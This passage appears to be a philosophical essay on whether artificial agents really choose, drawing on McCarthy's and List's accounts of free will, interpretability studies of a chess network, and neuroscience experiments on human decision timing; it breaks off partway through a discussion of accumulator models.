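# When does a machine really choose? Criteria for attributing choice to artificial agents

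## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine chooses

To choose is to select one of several open courses of action in a way that depends on one's own aims and view of the situation. Whether a machine can do this is a question for the philosophy of action, and software that acts on people's behalf has made it a practical one. Suppose Maria wants to take a friend to dinner. She considers an Italian and a Thai restaurant near her office, remembers that the friend dislikes chilli, and books the Italian. Her neighbour has the same plan but leaves the job to an AI agent, a program that can search the web and fill in forms. The program compares the same two restaurants, finds an old message about the friend's dislike of chilli, and also books the Italian. Nobody doubts that Maria chose, but many people would say that the program only computed.

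Suppose a neighbour asks a program to book a table for dinner, and someone says the program did not really choose the restaurant. They could mean quite different things, and evidence against one would not answer the others. They might mean that the code, the request and the web pages together determined the result, so no other pick was possible. They might mean that the aim was the neighbour's and not the program's. They might mean that the program feels nothing, neither appetite nor attraction to either of two good menus. Or they might mean that the program does not know what it is doing, because it produces strings of characters that reserve a table without understanding what a table or a dinner is.

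The objection that a program's aim is borrowed looks weak when applied to a human assistant. If Maria's boss asks her to book his dinner, the aim is his, but she still chooses the restaurant. She also has a say in whether to take on the errand, which the program perhaps lacks. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) quotes his colleague Sven Nyholm, who sees what others call machines acting on their own as human–robot collaboration, since people start, supervise and manage the work. List answers that a system may choose while it is active even if someone else has to activate it, much as a hibernating animal's agency lies dormant. He imagines a military drone that watches a coastline over a long period and responds to threats that nobody listed in advance. Such a drone would take the initiative in how it carried out its task, but someone else would still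 have set the task, so the example leaves open whether a machine could ever refuse one.

The booking program is built around a language model, a mathematical function with billions of internal numbers that engineers have tuned on huge quantities of text until it predicts well what comes next. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which engineers call sampling, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. On its own, this process only produces more text. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a goal, a memory and tools. Software scans the model's text for commands in an agreed format, such as a search for restaurants open at eight, carries them out, adds the results to the text and runs the model again until the job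 is done. The neighbour gets his table when the model's text includes a command to the restaurant's booking page and the software carries it out.

### Agency, choice, consciousness, responsibility

"Does it really choose?" can stand for any of four questions. Is the system an agent, able to act towards goals at all? Does it choose, or is there only ever one course open to it? Is it conscious, so that there is something it is like to be that system? Is it responsible, so that praise and blame are appropriate? Many writers also speak of free will, by which they usually mean the capacity for choice together with control over what follows from it. List's test for free will, for instance, requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control, and leaves out consciousness and morality.

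List separates choice from both consciousness and moral responsibility. Speaking to the journalist John Horgan in *Free Will Is Real*, he gave corporations as an example of agents that pursue goals without, as he supposes, any experience of doing so. A being that has experiences but controls nothing is also at least conceivable. On his view, great apes plausibly choose but largely lack the capacity for moral thought, so it would be odd to hold a chimpanzee to account like an adult human. Choice would then be necessary but not sufficient for responsibility. Some philosophers, however, hold that agency itself requires consciousness. On their view, a machine that feels nothing is not an agent, so the question of whether it chooses does not arise.

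People outside philosophy seem to readily link whether a machine chooses to whether it is conscious. In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall used imaginary humanoid robots to explore how attributions of consciousness and free will are related. According to *Feeling free* (2019), a Conscious Entities blog post on Nahmias's research, people ascribe free will to robots more readily when told that the robots are conscious, and they give most weight to subjective experience, especially emotional experience. People may be wrong about choice, but findings about what they believe help explain why arguments about a machine's choices often turn into arguments about its feelings.

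### Determinism, and why chance does not help

The complaint that the program's pick was never open belongs to an older dispute about determinism. A system is deterministic if its complete state at one time fixes all its later states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* applies this idea to the whole world, so that the way things are at one moment, together with the laws of nature, settles everything afterwards. Determinism differs from fate, which would bring an event about no matter what anyone did, and from predictability. A chaotic system can be deterministic even though no finite predictor can forecast it, and a person can be easy to predict whether or not determinism is true. List dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends know what he will order in a restaurant, but he still considers himself to be choosing. The fact that the neighbour could have guessed "Italian"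 is therefore not evidence for or against a choice.

Philosophers state determinism as a thesis about the whole world because events in any smaller part of it can depend on things outside that part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, who stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star catches her eye. A month earlier, the star's light had not yet reached the solar system, so nothing in the solar system at that time fixed what she would do. Similarly, the booking program's code determines the choice of the Italian restaurant only in combination with the web pages it will load and the random numbers it will draw. The claim that "the output was fixed" is therefore false if it means fixed by the code alone. If it means fixed by the code and everything else that affects the result, it may well be true, but in a deterministic world the same holds for Maria.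 The encyclopedia notes that there is no agreement on whether determinism is true, or even on whether anyone could find out.

Incompatibilists hold that free will and determinism exclude each other. Some of them conclude that nobody has free will, while others, called libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics), conclude that determinism is false. Compatibilists think that a free choice can exist in a deterministic world. List cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. The survey is not evidence that compatibilism is true, but it does mean that many philosophers would not accept "computers are deterministic" as enough to show that machines cannot choose freely.

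Compatibilists disagree about how to treat the idea of open options. Daniel Dennett, in some of his writings, drops it. His example is Martin Luther, who is supposed to have refused to recant with the words "Here I stand; I can do no other". Dennett regards the refusal as free even though Luther could not have acted otherwise. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. Other compatibilists keep the phrase "could have done otherwise" but take it to mean that the person would have succeeded had she tried. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, objects that this weakens the notion. The booking program supports his objection to some extent, because it would have booked the Thai restaurant if its comparison had favoured it, and almost any program with a branch would pass the same test.

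Chance, which the booking program already has in its sampling step, raises what philosophers call the problem of luck, even if it opens up the program's options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* illustrates the problem with a person who decides to steal. Suppose there was a real chance, right up to the moment of decision, that she would decide otherwise. Then there is a possible world exactly like ours until that moment in which she does decide otherwise. Nothing about her or the world beforehand accounts for the difference, so the difference is luck, and it is hard to see how she could be responsible for it. Moore's *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection* states the worry in terms of control: if the agent's own states do not determine whether the action occurs, its occurrence is beyond her control.

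We can actually run the thought experiment on a program. If we restore the booking program to exactly the same state and let it draw new random numbers, it may book the Thai restaurant the second time. The random numbers explain the difference, and it would be strange to say they give the program more control.

One libertarian answer, described by Alfred Mele, is that chance operates earlier, in which beliefs come to mind during deliberation, while the person's judgement may then settle the decision. The equivalent in the booking case would be chance in which restaurants the search turns up, followed by a strict comparison. This protects the agent's control over the last step, but the decision can then follow from events that were never up to the agent, and incompatibilists do not usually count such a decision as free. Other libertarians hold that the agent herself is a cause, in addition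 to any events inside her. Critics reply that this does not explain what her control consists in. The simplest libertarian theory on which events cause actions adds indeterminism to a good compatibilist account. Its defenders therefore need a working account of control first, just as compatibilists do, and a random number generator does not provide one.

### What counts as an agent

In artificial intelligence, calling a system an "agent" implies very little about it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which List quotes, describes the field as "the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". A spam filter arguably meets that description, since it receives incoming mail and sorts it. Elsewhere Russell and Norvig expect somewhat more of agents, including that they adapt to change and pursue goals.

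Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defined the notion more strictly without referring to minds. They require interactivity (the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomy (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptability (it can change the rules by which its state changes). A system has these properties only relative to a "level of abstraction", which is the set of features one chooses to observe.

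The booking program shows why that last clause matters. The neighbour sees only the requests and bookings. For him the program is autonomous, since it searches for ten minutes without a word from him, and adaptable, since it stops proposing noisy restaurants after he complains about one. An engineer who can see the memory file and all the text that enters the model will describe the same program differently. To her each step is a response to new input, and the complaint is one more item of data, processed by the same rules as before. Floridi and Sanders accept this result, because on their account agenthood depends on the level of abstraction. A reader who wanted a fact about the machine that doesn't depend on the observer will find this hard to accept.

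They also count some such systems as moral agents, good or evil depending on whether their actions respect a threshold on the observed features, and they state that a moral agent in this sense need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. Their definition of "agent" therefore leaves open whether such a system chooses. List points to a passage where they come close to answering that question. They reserve free will in the full sense for beings with "special internal states", but grant that artificial agents could have acted differently had they chosen differently, and could have chosen differently.

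The philosophy of action requires far more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception on which an agent is a being that can act intentionally. On this conception, acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason, where the agent has a goal and a view about how to reach it that together make sense of what she does. An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Someone who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar intends to turn on the light but not to alert the burglar. This distinction helps make the complaint that the program does not know what it is doing more exact. The program's output can be described as a string of characters, a command or a dinner reservation, and we can ask under which of these descriptions, if any, the program intended it.

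The standard theory explains intentional action by its causes. It requires an agent to have the right goals and beliefs, and requires these to cause the behaviour in the right way. Donald Davidson's example is a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and intends to loosen his grip. The intention so unnerves him that his hands slip. His intention caused the movement he intended, but he did not perform the action of letting go. An observer who saw only the intention and the result would wrongly conclude that he did, and could make the same mistake about a machine whose outputs match its goals.

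Some philosophers require still more. Harry Frankfurt thought that persons differ from other agents in caring about their own motives, wanting to have some desires and to be without others. Michael Bratman emphasizes the long-term policies by which people decide which of their desires to treat as reasons. Either idea would support the worry about the borrowed aim, since Maria can endorse or reject her boss's errand and it is far from clear that the program can. Mele replies that such accounts describe refined kinds of agency, and that a creature without these may still act intentionally.

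Whether a machine is an agent in the thick sense depends on whether it has beliefs, desires or intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two views on this question. On one view, central to Dennett's intentional stance, it is right to ascribe such states wherever doing so predicts behaviour well, and there is then no obvious obstacle to ascribing them to machines. Realists also require the right kind of internal states, and they think it far from obvious that machines have them. A company that sells an "AI agent" has shown at most that its product is an agent in the thin sense.

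### Whether the verdict can come first

Each complaint about the booking program compares it with Maria. To say that its pick was fixed and hers was not, we have to know something about how hers came about. The other comparisons require knowing something about where her aims come from and what her feelings contribute. An engineer with a complete log could in principle write down every arithmetical step between the neighbour's request and the program's reservation, but nobody has an explanation of how the processes in Maria's brain led to her thought about the chilli and then to her booking.

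Some take this as a reason for caution about denying choice to machines, since anyone who disqualifies the program on some ground should show that the same ground does not disqualify people. List is less troubled by the gap, because his test is whether agency and choice belong to the best explanation of what a system does, and Maria's friends can explain her booking without knowing anything about her neurons. A realist about mental states has more reason to worry, because it is hard to look for the right internal states in a machine without knowing what they are in a person. So besides the question of what a real choice requires, there is a question about evidence, namely whether anyone can reach a justified verdict on the machine before someone can explain how human choices arise.

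## A chess program: options inside a deterministic machine

A chess program is a useful test of the objection that a machine's pick was never open, because its programmer can remove all chance from it and read every step it takes. Suppose a simple program is playing White, with only a king on a1 and a pawn on h4. Black has a king on a8, a pawn on g6 and an unprotected bishop on b1, next to White's king. White has exactly three legal moves: the king can take the bishop or step to b2, or the pawn can advance to h5.

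The program lists these moves, works out Black's best reply to each and counts the material that remains, with one point for a pawn and three for a bishop. If the king takes the bishop, each side has one pawn left, so the score is 0. If the king steps to b2, Black keeps the bishop and the score is −3. If the pawn advances, Black's pawn captures it and the score is −4. The program takes the bishop, and it will do the same every time it is given this position. A strong engine looks much further ahead and judges positions more subtly, but it also scores the possible moves and plays the one with the highest score.

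### McCarthy's simple free will

The computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that such a program has choices in the most basic sense in which people have them. In an essay on free will in robots, McCarthy (2000) described a program that goes down its list of moves, gives each a score and plays the highest. Because it considers alternatives, he ascribed a little free will to it, and none to a car. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, turned the idea into a theory. One part of the system computes the possible actions and their consequences, and another part decides which consequences are preferable and acts. For two actions, the rule is:

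Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = a1 if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)), otherwise a2

Here s is the present situation, and Result(a1, s) is the situation that would follow from action a1, in whatever simplified form the actor represents it. In McCarthy's example, greedy John prefers any situation in which he is richer. One action would leave him with two million dollars and the other with one million, so we can deduce that he will take the first. The theory of results is non-deterministic because it describes what would follow from each action but leaves open which one occurs, which is determined by the rule for choosing. A deterministic machine can therefore represent the different futures its possible actions would lead to and use them to determine which action it takes.

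Behaviour does not determine whether a system has this kind of free will. The usual tic-tac-toe program compares moves, but the game has so few positions that a programmer could instead store a move for each one in a table. The two programs would play identically, but on McCarthy's account only the one that compares moves has choices. Ken Thompson built table-based programs for chess endings with up to five pieces. The position above has five, so a table could hold it. A program that looked it up would also take the bishop, but without considering the pawn.

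McCarthy gave "can" an exact meaning. He pictured the world as a set of machines that send each other signals. To find out what one machine can do, we cut its outgoing lines and send signals along them ourselves. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would bring it about, regardless of what the machine would actually have sent. If we cut the line between the chess program and the board and send "pawn to h5", the pawn advances. So the program could have moved the pawn, although it never will in this position. It could not have moved the king to a2, because the bishop attacks that square and the rules forbid the move.

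McCarthy acknowledged that, under this definition, what a system can do depends on its place in the world and not on its insides. The program with the table could also have moved the pawn, and so could one that always plays the first legal move it finds. He also admitted that the answer depends on where we draw the boundary between the system and the world. If we draw it at a man's joints, he can jump over a building, since some movement of the joints would carry him over. If we draw it between his spinal cord and his muscles, he can't, because his muscles are too weak, but he can ride a unicycle even if he never learned how. McCarthy thought each of these notions of "can" was useful and saw no need to pick the best one.

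The later theory's requirement of internal comparison excludes most programs, because few work out the consequences of each of several actions before acting.

An incompatibilist will object that none of this made the pawn move a real option, because the full state of the computer allowed only one result. McCarthy replied that a reasoner needs his sense of "can". Until the program finishes its calculation, it has not computed what it will do, so it has to treat every legal move as available. He added that East Germany deprived its citizens of choices in his sense, though not of the freedom that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics. The example shows that the compatibilist notion matters to people, but other notions may matter too. Someone who thinks real choice needs an undetermined future will say that the program represents options it does not have.

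### Having choices and knowing about them

McCarthy distinguished having choices from being conscious of them, which takes more structure. The program above examines its three moves one by one and compares only their scores. A human player also considers the set of moves as a whole. She will notice that White's position is "cramped", meaning that few moves avoid disaster, and may try to cramp her opponent in return. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. McCarthy guessed that a program that played as well as Deep Blue with a millionth of the computation would need a more elaborate choice structure of this sort.

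In the 2005 paper he said that a system that can report its options and its intention to find the best one has what people call the sensation of free will. The chess programs of the time did not have it. He uses "conscious" here to describe what a system represents about itself. A program that can list its options on request will not satisfy someone who thinks choosing requires feeling.

McCarthy believed that almost no animal behaviour meets his criterion, because it doesn't involve comparing consequences, though he knew of reports that apes sometimes compare them. To test this, he proposed an experiment in which an ape pushes a prize off a shelf to the left or the right. The prize bounces off six baffles, each set one way or the other, and ends up with the ape or with a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If an ape trained on 32 of them managed the other 32 without further trial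 and error, McCarthy would conclude that it was predicting where the prize would go. Behaviour can therefore be evidence of the internal process, provided the test includes situations for which the animal cannot have already learned a response.

### The intentional stance

Someone playing against the program will probably ignore its code and reason that it wants to win material, sees that the bishop is unprotected, and will therefore take the bishop. This is Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent in order to predict it. The physical stance instead predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's construction. Dennett calls anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance an intentional system (quoted in List). The chess computer has been a standard example since Dennett's early papers, because the intentional stance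 helps its opponents far more than circuit diagrams do.

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, similarly argued that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs or free will to a machine when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Such ascriptions can be useful even when we have the complete program, because we may be unable to observe the machine's current state, a simulation may be a billion times too slow, and an engineer may find a fault sooner by asking which false belief the program holds.

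McCarthy ascribed beliefs and a goal to a thermostat, partly to provoke people who regarded such talk as sloppy. The thermostat can believe only that the room is too cold, that it is too hot or that it is OK, and its one goal is for the room to be OK. McCarthy granted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat. Their advantage is that they stay the same across many kinds of thermostat that measure temperature in different ways.

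He also thought Dennett had credited chess programs with too much. They had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. No program of the time could represent the thought that Black has a weak pawn and that White might cramp Black's position by putting pressure on it.

The program that looks up its moves in a table has no choices by McCarthy's criterion, but under Dennett's intentional stance it is as much an intentional system as its twin, because its opponent can predict it just as well by supposing that it wants the bishop. Both views can be right, since being an agent requires less than having a choice. Still, the case shows that predicting a machine's moves correctly cannot establish that the machine compared any moves.

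### Agent or device?

In Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, the contrast between the two stances becomes a calculation. An observer records what goes into a system and what comes out, and considers two hypotheses. On the device hypothesis, a rule maps inputs directly to outputs. On the agent hypothesis, the system has a goal and mostly does what best serves it. Each hypothesis covers many specific descriptions, so the observer averages over them, giving each a weight:

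D = Σ (weight of rule) × P(behaviour | rule)

A = Σ (weight of goal) × P(behaviour | goal)

If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and what was in the square in front of it, which still allowed more than 10^14 deterministic rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, A was about 12 in a million and D about 13 in a billion, so the probability that it was an agent was about 99.9%. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis was far more probable. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent because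 no simple rule explained its route better.

The test's result depends on which descriptions the observer allows. When the triangle followed the walls, the result strongly favoured a device. The four goals tested did not include avoiding walls, though Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say the triangle wants to do this. A different list of goals could have changed the figures. They accept that the result depends on the observer and call the probability subjective. An observer with different background knowledge may reasonably reach another verdict about the same machine.

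Orseau and colleagues also discuss examples of Dennett's. Saying that a stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. They see a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which proposes moves without any search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. Yet they describe the network as entirely reactive, and McCarthy denied free will to systems that react directly to a situation.

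### McCarthy against List

List denies that the chess computer has free will. He concedes that one can describe it as considering all the legal moves and choosing the one that its objective function rates best. But one can also describe it as a deterministic system whose states are board configurations, with a rule that takes each state to the next. List thinks this second description explains the computer's behaviour equally well, though it mentions no agent, options or choice. To pass his best-explanation test, a description in terms of choice must explain the behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, so the chess computer and the thermostat fail, while people usually pass.

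In a footnote, List raises a doubt about his own argument. If we need the original objective function to define the rule that takes one state to the next, perhaps we have not got rid of the language of choice. The position with the bishop shows how serious this doubt is. We could write the rule as a table in which this position leads to "king takes b1", but nobody could write out such a table for the whole game. Otherwise we have to say that the next state is the highest-scoring one the legal moves allow, which brings the options and the preference back into the description.

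List could answer that the program's code is itself a fairly short mechanical description. It generates some lists, does arithmetic and returns the largest number, and "option" and "best" would be only our labels for parts of this process. The comparison with the table program makes that answer less convincing. Both programs make the same moves, but the labels fit only one, so they pick out a real difference in how the programs work. One could still argue that this difference is too slight to count as free will. McCarthy meant to describe the simplest case, and List is asking for more than that.

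The two criteria can lead to opposite rankings of great apes and chess programs. List finds it plausible that great apes choose but denies that chess computers do, while McCarthy was sure that chess programs choose and was doubtful about apes.

Under List's criterion, whether a system counts as choosing also depends on how hard it is to explain without mentioning aims. He is willing to treat an AI system like a person in this respect if it is so complex that non-intentional explanations are practically infeasible. A small program that compares every move may then fail because its code fits on a few pages, while an opaque network may pass even though nobody knows whether it compares anything.

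### Networks that play without searching

McCarthy conjectured that any successful chess program must have at least simple free will. A lookup table is infeasible for the full game, and every program he knew of looked ahead. Neural networks now offer a test of the conjecture. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, to approximate a much stronger chess program. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), they reached grandmaster-level strength without search. Such a network takes in a position, passes it once through a fixed series of layers and produces a move. No part of its code lists moves and tries them out. Either strong chess does not require comparing consequences, or the network has learned to do something similar inside its layers.

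Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for the second possibility in Leela Chess Zero, a leading neural chess engine. They removed the search that Leela normally combines with its network, and the network alone still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million adjustable numbers. It keeps a separate set of values for each square of the board, which lets researchers see where it stores information.

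The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its internal values for h4 should affect its choice of first move. To test this, the researchers ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the values for a single square from the altered run into the original one. When they copied the values for the square of White's second move, h4 in the example, the network became much less likely to choose the right first move. In layer 10, the average effect was enough to cut the probability of that move from 50% to 13%. The effect was much smaller in most other places. A simple decoder could also read White's second move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy, compared with 15%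 for a network with random weights.

This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to decide on the present one. It is not yet evidence of choice in McCarthy's sense, because Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. They also picked positions likely to require look-ahead, so the results do not show how the network handles ordinary positions.

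*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that, in 609 puzzles with alternative continuations, interfering with the squares relevant to one line often led the network to pick the other. A decoder also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both sides' moves, though much less accurately at that distance. The results varied greatly with the type of position, but they support the view that the network considers more than one line at a time. McCarthy's theory also requires that the network evaluate where each line leads and act on the result.

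Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that that last link can fail in the same network. For each layer, they read off the move the network would play if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move appeared in a middle layer and had disappeared by the end. The network still performed the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described in these cases. But most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network ended up with a quiet move instead.

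Sandmann and colleagues traced this to the late layers, which increasingly favour safe play. When they steered the network against that tendency, it found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles where it had previously lost that move in the late layers. A separate output estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of these puzzles it rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network played. In a person, we might call that acting against one's better judgement, but the comparison is loose because engineers train the two outputs on different targets and nothing forces them to agree.

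Anyone can check whether the simple program meets McCarthy's criterion by reading its code, but checking Leela takes laborious experiments, and the answer seems to differ from one position to the next. That variation is consistent with McCarthy's view that free will is not all-or-nothing. He also expected some unevenness in people, because with practice they often respond immediately instead of comparing consequences. A chess master who takes the bishop at a glance may, for that move, meet his criterion no better than the table does.

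## People choosing in the laboratory: what is known about how human choices arise

Jenner and colleagues could copy numbers from one run of Leela into another and see whether the move changed. Nobody can do this with a person deciding where to eat. Researchers mostly record brain activity from outside the skull and compare it with what people do and report. Because the recordings are noisy, much of this work concerns very small choices, such as when to bend a wrist, which a subject can repeat forty times in a row.

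### When to move

For a second or so before people move of their own accord, the voltage at the top of the scalp slowly becomes more negative. Kornhuber and Deecke discovered this build-up, known as the readiness potential, in 1965 using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The discovery raised the question of whether people are already aware of wanting to move when the build-up begins. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) set out to measure when the build-up and the awareness each began.

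Six students took part, but one gave too few usable recordings. Each watched a spot of light circle a dial once every 2.56 seconds. After the first full turn, the students could flick the fingers or wrist of their right hand at any time. They were told to let the urge come by itself, without planning. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active, and a computer averaged the EEG over 40 movements because the readiness potential is too faint to measure reliably in a single movement.

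When the students reported no planning, the main build-up of brain activity began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. They reported first being aware of wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle activity, roughly 350 milliseconds after the build-up began. In series where they had planned some of the movements, the gap between build-up and awareness was about 800 milliseconds.

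The result depends on how well people can time their own wishes. To test this, the researchers gave the students weak pulses on the back of the hand at unpredictable times and had them report these in the same way. On average the reports were about 50 milliseconds too early. If the students made the same error about their wishes, the true gap was slightly larger than the measured one. But the students also reported that they had moved about 85 milliseconds before the muscle became active, so they were not simply timing the movement. No instrument can measure when a wish begins, and Libet and colleagues acknowledged that they had to rely on the students' reports.

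They concluded that the brain starts a spontaneous act, or at least starts preparing it, before the person is aware of any intention. They limited this conclusion to quick, unplanned acts done without deliberating first. They also noted that people became aware of the wish to move early enough to stop the movement, and some students reported suppressing urges. In *Do We Have Free Will?*, Libet (1999) argued that free will might consist in this power to veto. But a veto may have unconscious causes too. In the *There Is No Free Won't* experiment, whether people decided to respond at once or hold back depended partly on how prepared their motor system already was when they were told to decide.

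*The performance of mind* raises a different objection: Libet's students had consciously decided to move before any readiness potential began, since they had agreed to do so in every trial, and only the exact moment was undecided. This limits what we can learn about choice from the experiment, because nothing the students wanted made one moment better than the next, whereas Maria's booking depends on what she wants and what she knows about her friend.

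### Left or right

*Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* argues that the readiness potential might also help to bring about a decision without affecting which option the person picks. Testing this requires at least two options, so Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, gave people a choice of two buttons, one under each index finger. The subjects lay in a scanner that measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow nerve cell activity with a delay of a few seconds. They watched letters that changed every half second, pressed either button when they felt the urge, and then reported which letter was on the screen when they decided. On average they pressed about 22 seconds into a trial, and they dated nearly nine in ten of their decisions to the last second before the press.

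The researchers then trained a program to tell "left" trials from "right" trials by the fine pattern of activity in one small patch of brain at a time, and tested it on trials not used in training. Two regions carried information about the choice well before the subjects reported making it. One was the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, and the other lay further back, around the precuneus. The information was present in the frontopolar cortex seven seconds before the reported decision. Soon and colleagues estimated that the neural activity occurred up to ten seconds before the decision, allowing for the delay in the blood signal.

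They write that these regions encoded the choice "with high accuracy", but the scale on which they plot the results for both regions runs only from 50% to 60%. Guessing would be right half the time, so the program did better than chance, but at least four in ten of its predictions were wrong. The early activity may have settled the choice, and the scanner may have measured it poorly. Or it may only have made one button somewhat more likely, with the rest of the process happening later. We can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

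Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner, looking only at the frontopolar cortex. They again found patterns that predicted the choice, and the patterns became more stable as the decision approached. They had selected their twelve subjects in advance for pressing both buttons about equally often and at a moderate pace. After the original study, John-Dylan Haynes, who worked on both, and his colleagues said they did not yet know where the final decision occurs, or whether a person can still reverse a choice that these regions have prepared (Medical Xpress, 2008).

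### How evidence adds up to a decision

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick decisions between two options, describes how a choice can lean one way from the start and still be undecided until the last moment.

Suppose someone has to say which of two patches on a screen is brighter, and the difference is small. Each moment of looking gives a slightly unreliable impression. According to the model, the brain adds these impressions to a running tally, y, which starts at 0. Impressions that favour the left patch raise the tally and those that favour the right patch lower it. If the tally reaches an upper bound, +a, the person answers "left". If it reaches the lower bound, −a, the answer is "right". *Semantic influences on object detection* gives the change in the tally over a short time dt as:

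dy = v dt + dn

Here v is the drift, the average push of the evidence towards one answer, and dn is random noise with mean 0 and variance s² dt. The tally's unit is arbitrary, so modellers usually set s to 1.

How likely is the tally to reach the upper bound first? Consider the quantity exp(−2vy/s²), and suppose v is positive. At every step the drift lowers the average value of this quantity. The noise raises it, because an exponential curve bends upwards. With the factor 2v/s² these two effects cancel exactly, so the average stays at its starting value, exp(0) = 1. When the process ends, the tally is at +a with probability P or at −a with probability 1 − P. Therefore:

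P × exp(−2va/s²) + (1 − P) × exp(2va/s²) = 1

Solving this for P gives the choice formula:

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

With v = 0.2, a = 1 and s = 1, exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, so P is 1/1.67, or about 60%. With no drift, P is 50%. The formula has the same form as the one for a language model that draws one of two candidate words at random.

An observer who knew only the direction of this drift could predict the answer correctly 60% of the time, before the tally reached either bound. We don't know whether the early patterns in the scanner study were a drift of this kind. But predicting a choice with 60% accuracy does not prove that the brain has already made it.

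The model also predicts how long decisions take. The average time until the tally reaches a bound is (a/v) × tanh(va/s²), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. In the example this is 0.99, in the unit of time used for the drift. If the patches differ more clearly and v rises to 1, the person is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 on average. If v stays at 0.2 but a more cautious person raises a to 2, accuracy rises to 69% and the average time to 3.8. Easier tasks should therefore make answers faster and more accurate, and caution should make them more accurate but slower. *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making* lists both effects among the many findings the model can account for.

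The model also predicts that most response times will be fairly short, with a long tail of slow ones, and experimenters generally find this pattern. In its simplest form, the model implies that wrong answers take as long on average as right ones, but in real data they may be slower or faster. Modellers account for slow errors by letting the drift vary from trial to trial, and for fast errors by letting the starting point vary. These additions improve the fit but make the model harder to refute.

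*Cognitive Control of Working Memory* reports that the diffusion model has accounted for both accuracy and the full spread of response times in simple tasks, and has been useful for decisions based on perception, memory and value. However, *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* points out that the model assumes a decision has a single stage, with constant drift and bounds. These assumptions are reasonable for a one-second judgement of brightness. We also can't tell from the model whether anything in the brain happens by chance, because the noise stands for every influence the modeller has not tracked, and a fully deterministic brain could produce it.

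### Noise that reaches a threshold

The students in Libet's experiment had no evidence to add up, because no moment to act was better than another. Libet and colleagues had considered the possibility that the brain "decided" only once random fluctuations reached a threshold. They replied that something must still have pushed the fluctuations in one direction when the readiness potential began, so the brain would have started the act before the person was aware of it.

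Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, showed that the build-up can appear without any such push at its start. Their model has one threshold and a tally that leaks:

dy = (I − ky) dt + noise

The instruction to move at some point in the trial supplies a weak, constant push, I. The leak, k, pulls the tally back towards zero, more strongly the higher the tally is. The push soon raises the tally to a level fairly close to the threshold, where the leak balances the push. The tally then fluctuates around that level, and the person moves when a random rise carries it over the threshold.

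The slow build-up comes from how researchers compute the average. They use only stretches of EEG that end in a movement and line them up at that moment. Since the tally changes gradually, it was probably already high shortly before it crossed the threshold, and somewhat high before that. Averaging a river's level over the days before each flood would produce a similar curve, even though the river often rises just as much without flooding.

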